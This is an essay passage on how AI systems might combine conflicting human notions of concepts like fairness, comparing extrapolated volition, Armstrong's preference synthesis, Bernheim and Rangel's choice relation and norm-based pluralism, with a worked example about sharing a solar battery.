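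If "fair" is a patchwork, we should expect this. As with pitch, a speaker's verdict on an in-between case depends on where they start, so a person who reflects first on contracts may extend "fair" differently from one who starts with lifeboats.

Yudkowsky wrote that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different stable results, each best by its own standard, and that he could accept this if the world turned out to be a nice place to live. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes combining all the stable positions that humanity could reach by reflection and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them. That would work if most routes of reflection ended in roughly the same place. But if a third of them led to each of the three rankings that divided the town, the residents would have the same circle after reflection as before.

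Carlsmith grants that idealised selves who disagree may still have much in common. For example, few would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Extrapolation could therefore be good at ruling out terrible goals even if it can't identify one best goal. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that vetoing an outcome should need less agreement than choosing one.

### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, and Armstrong has proposed a way to supply the extra assumptions needed to infer them. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research agenda, in which people build the right assumptions into an AI system, which then does most of the inferring.

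One of these assumptions concerns where to find preferences. Armstrong looks for them in people's mental models, when someone compares two situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He calls the preferences found this way *partial preferences*, and accepts that nothing in nature forces us to define preferences like this.

In Armstrong's proposal, a program would collect partial preferences by asking short questions, because long questioning can create new preferences. It would group similar preferences and extend each group to all possible situations, so that a wish not to walk down a certain alley becomes a general aversion to violence and theft. It would then weight each group by how strongly the person feels and add the groups together. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights. The result is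 one utility function for one person. Armstrong wants a utility function because he thinks such goals are less likely to drift when an agent modifies itself.

Armstrong expects contradictions to cause less trouble than they seem to, because a compromise is nearly always available. An altruist with murderous urges, for example, could do charity work and play violent games online. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so any such function would misdescribe people to some degree. Armstrong doesn't deny this. He aims for a function that is adequate and avoids disasters. He put the chance of reaching a safe AI system by this route at 10 per cent or a little more.

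Armstrong's remarks on the word "natural" come close to describing a patchwork. People who prefer natural products expect them to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting. These features often go together in a farm shop but may not in new surroundings. Armstrong suggests that when a word like this no longer works, the program should use the features the word suggested, since they extend better to new cases. To judge meat grown from cells in a tank, it would consider whether the meat is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, rather than whether it is natural.

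This is a good repair, similar to how physicists replace "weight" with mass and the strength of gravity. But the program can make it only if it treats "natural" as having several parts. If it has already grouped every remark about natural food together and fitted one scale to them, the parts are hard to recover. The repair also gives the meat three scores instead of one, and the strength of people's feelings in the farm shop is poor evidence of how they would trade these features off, since they seldom had to do so there.

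Extending a preference to all situations can also require knowledge that nobody has. Many people want the world to contain pleasant experiences. To extend that wish to every possible physical object, a program would have to determine which objects have experiences. When a reader raised this problem, Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't solve it.

Another problem arises when a program has to serve many people. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's function by its intensity and adding them all together. He notes the objection that many people's preferences are about how others behave, including their religion. Suppose a thousand villagers each put one unit of weight on a neighbour attending their church, and she puts 500 units on staying at home. Simple addition then favours sending her to church. Someone has to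 decide whether some preferences should count at all before the weights can be set.

### Keeping the comparisons that hold in every context

Economists often treat what a person chooses as what is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, adapt this rule to people whose choices conflict. They consider a person's choices from many sets of options and under many *ancillary conditions*. These are features of a situation, such as the order of a list or the moment of choosing, that may affect what she chooses but that a planner doesn't treat as relevant. An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available.

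Their relation leaves some pairs of options unranked, but it can never form a cycle. Suppose a resident, offered the town's plans in pairs, chooses the clinic over the park, the park over the library and the library over the clinic. If she is then offered all three, she has to choose one even though the plan that beat it is available. If she picks the library, the park no longer ranks above it. The library still ranks above the clinic and the clinic above the park, but there is no ranking between the library and the park. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, provided that she makes a choice from every finite set of options.

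Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if a person would choose an option from a set under at least one condition that counts, P* ranks nothing in that set above it. Among all the relations with this property, P* ranks the most pairs. So a planner who wants to rank more pairs than P* does must be willing to call some of the person's choices mistakes.

The student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed chose the safe bet over the long shot, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. If we count pricing as another way of choosing between the bets, he chose the safe bet under one condition and the long shot under the other. Neither is unambiguously chosen, so P* doesn't rank them. An economist using P* could report that both bets are better than losing money for certain, but not which bet the student should get.

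We could instead read each price as a series of choices between a bet and a sum of money. The student would then choose 500 points over the safe bet and the long shot over 500 points. He also chose the safe bet over the long shot, so his choices would form a cycle, and what P* implies would depend on which option he would choose if offered all three.

| Choice from all three | What P* ranks | Pair it leaves unranked |
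|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | Safe bet over long shot, long shot over 500 points | Safe bet and 500 points |
| Long shot | Long shot over 500 points, 500 points over safe bet | Safe bet and long shot |
| 500 points | 500 points over safe bet, safe bet over long shot | 500 points and long shot |

So on this reading, the two bets remain unranked only if he would take the long shot. In the other two cases, the safe bet ranks higher.

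An economist who thinks that people overprice long shots could exclude the prices from the evidence, and P* would again rank the safe bet higher. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but want economists to state their reasons openly. They also admit that if every conceivable situation counted, people's choices might be so inconsistent that they would be almost useless as a guide. Adding a situation can remove comparisons from P* but can never add one between options that people have already compared.

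Patchwork concepts make it harder to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. The order in which a waiter reads the menu clearly counts as one. But a resident might favour the clinic when a questionnaire mentions illness and the library when it mentions cost. If the wording influenced her without giving her a reason, it is an ancillary condition. If it brought to mind a sound notion of a better plan, it gave her a reason. Bernheim and Rangel say that analysts may draw this line in different places but can't avoid drawing it by treating every detail as part of the option. Each option would then appear in only one choice, and nobody could learn anything from that choice about any other.

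If a person has a consistent ranking in each context, and makes every choice in every context, then P* amounts to unanimity: x P* y exactly when x is above y in all her rankings. Suppose a resident's three notions give the three rankings that divided the town. No two plans come in the same order in all three, so P* doesn't rank any of them above another. If someone proposed a rubbish tip as a fourth plan, all three notions would put it last, and so would P*. P* reflects what the notions have in common, but it doesn't help a town that already knew it didn't want a tip decide what to build.

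### Keeping the patches and governing their borders

The proposals so far all try to produce one ranking, even if it has gaps. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they use AI, reports that in formal models of people with conflicting objectives, no single objective can satisfy them all. It describes several methods that still combine many people's views into one guiding system, whether by aggregating them, looking for principles that people could agree on, or writing a constitution.

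Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against basing alignment on preferences. They deny that people are well described as roughly maximising a utility function, and that a rational agent must maximise one. Instead of one system that serves everybody's combined preferences, they propose many systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A tutoring program and a program that triages medical emergencies would then follow different norms, as teachers and nurses do. The result would be a set of limited systems with no overall goal.

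Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, describe a whole society in a similar way. Norms of appropriate behaviour vary from one context to the next, like the pieces of a patchwork quilt, and people can add new pieces. They reply to the charge of relativism that a quilt of any pattern holds together only if the stitching is sound. The stitching stands for the ways people learn norms, adapt them and settle conflicts. Leibo and colleagues argue that we can study these rigorously whatever the norms are.

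Keeping each notion of fairness for the cases it suits seems the most natural approach for a patchwork concept. Engineers do something similar when they print the name of the test beside a hardness number. The approach runs into difficulty when a case falls under two sets of norms, because someone has to decide which set applies.

Courts have long had to decide which of two conflicting sets of rules applies. In 1960 Georgia Babcock, from Rochester in New York, was injured when her neighbour's car crashed during a weekend trip to Ontario. Under Ontario's law at that time, a passenger riding as a guest could not sue the driver, but under New York's law she could. Traditionally, the law of the place of the accident decided such cases. New York's highest court gave up that rule in 1963 and let her sue, because everyone involved was from New York and only the accident had happened elsewhere. If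 she had sued in Ontario, she would probably have lost. The branch of law that decides whose law applies is called the conflict of laws, but each country has its own version, so these rules are a patchwork too.

Babcock could at least get an answer, because each court had authority over the people in front of it. Two AI systems that follow different norms may belong to different companies, and there may be no court to settle a dispute between them. Leibo and colleagues would answer that the main task is to build mechanisms for settling such disputes. They judge a mechanism largely by whether it keeps conflict from escalating out of control. This test is sensible but incomplete, because a navy in which every sailor accepts whipping may have very little conflict, and a rule that always favours the richer party can be stable if the poorer party has nowhere else to go.

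AI systems may also affect what people agree to. *Constructive Alignment* cites studies in which interacting with AI changed people's self-confidence and how they communicate. If people come to accept a program's norms because they have used it for years, their agreement is weaker evidence that the norms suit them. But people have always grown up under norms they later endorsed, so this weakens the case for agreed norms but doesn't defeat it.

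### Acting only where the patches agree

A more cautious approach is to let a machine act only when all the notions of a word lead to the same verdict. Parts of the earlier proposals already work this way. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI system to call a programmer or shut itself down safely, rather than guess, when people's wishes become too chaotic to predict. Armstrong suggested giving a slight negative value to extreme situations in which people's preferences become ambiguous, so that the system would tend to avoid them.

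Caution matters more for a system that pushes hard towards a goal. Suppose that for a certain man, x minutes of daily exercise improve his fitness by x points, and that he enjoys it by

x − x²/60

points. Both scores rise until he exercises for 30 minutes, so up to there "more exercise is better for him" is true by either notion. After that, his fitness keeps rising while his enjoyment falls, and at 60 minutes he enjoys it no more than staying in bed. A coach who suggests a few more minutes never has to choose between the notions if the man starts at 10. A program that maximises fitness goes straight past 30. Optimising a quantity tends to lead to cases of this kind, because the improvements that suit every notion run out first.

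Someone who stops exercising at 30 minutes gives up any benefit of continuing. That loss may be small for exercise, but new technology and unusual emergencies regularly produce cases in which familiar notions conflict. Doing nothing in such a case is also a choice, and it is usually wrong by some of those notions.

The rule also requires people to recognise disagreement before they act. The islanders who called flying creatures "aves" could not have noticed that their word had two possible meanings until an aeroplane flew over. Similarly, a machine that learned "fair" from familiar cases could be confident that every notion of fairness agreed, when it had simply never encountered a case where they differ.

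Finally, people's notions can agree and still be mistaken. Yudkowsky stresses that moral views have improved a great deal over the last few thousand years, and asks whether we too would look like barbarians to people a little way in the future. He writes that most people in 1800, even most abolitionists, would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. A machine that acted only on what all their notions supported would have done nothing to help such couples, so the rule preserves old mistakes while protecting against some new ones.

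### One battery and two kinds of fairness

Suppose two neighbouring households, the Ortegas and the Lunds, buy a battery together for their solar panels, with the Ortegas paying three quarters of the price and the Lunds a quarter. There is usually enough power for everyone, so nobody thinks about shares. Then a storm cuts off the grid for several days of heavy cloud, and the program that controls the battery has to divide the remaining 12 kilowatt-hours.

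People who buy something together usually think it fair for each to benefit in proportion to what they paid, which gives the Ortegas 9 and the Lunds 3. People who ration supplies in an emergency usually think it fair for everyone to get the same, which gives each household 6. Each notion of fairness is sound in its own domain, but this case belongs to both domains. As in the COMPAS dispute, people would still disagree after saying which notion they meant.

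Extrapolating the households' wishes would not help much. The households already know how much power is left and who paid what, so further thought would have to change how they weigh the two notions, and the result might depend on whether they thought first about shares in a business or rations in a lifeboat. Yudkowsky wanted his proposal to produce a few background rules for the world, not to manage households, so it would be unfair to dismiss it over this case. But the same question could come up on his scale, for example if people had to divide the resources of other planets between those who paid for the journey and everyone else.

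Armstrong's method would produce a definite answer. Suppose each notion gives a division a penalty that grows with its distance from that notion's ideal share, and the program looks for the division with the lowest weighted total penalty. The table gives the Ortegas' share.

| Weight on payment and on equality | Penalty equal to the distance | Penalty equal to the distance squared |
|---|---|---|
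| 50 and 50 | Anything from 6 to 9 | 7.5 |
| 51 and 49 | 9 | 7.53 |
| 67 and 33 | 9 | 8 |

With squared distances, the weights produce a compromise, as Armstrong expects, but with plain distances, a tiny difference in the weights is enough to make the division follow one notion of fairness entirely. The households never had to trade one notion against the other until the storm, so their feelings about fairness don't determine which formula is right. The programmer who picks the formula has more influence on the division than either household.

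Suppose that both households, asked how to share something they bought, would choose the available division closest to 9 for the Ortegas and 3 for the other household. Asked how neighbours should share in an emergency, they would choose the one closest to 6 each. If the wording counts as an ancillary condition, Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* rules out giving the Ortegas 5 or 10, because both households would choose 6 over 5 and 9 over 10 under either wording. P* doesn't rank any of the divisions that give the Ortegas 6 to 9 above another, so the program still has to pick one.

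A program that acted only where the notions agree would do better than that at first. Under both notions, the Ortegas are entitled to at least 6 kilowatt-hours and the Lunds to at least 3, so it could hand out 9 at once. But it would keep the last 3, enough to run an ordinary fridge for about two days, while both families' food spoiled, and neither notion of fairness supports that.

The two households could have prevented the problem by agreeing on a rule when they bought the battery, such as sharing equally in any blackout longer than a day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach would then work well without a theory of fairness. Even after the storm, the program could ask them, and neighbours who expect to live side by side for years have a strong reason to settle. If they can't, a court might eventually divide the cost of the spoiled food. Until then, the manufacturer's default setting will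 determine where the power goes.
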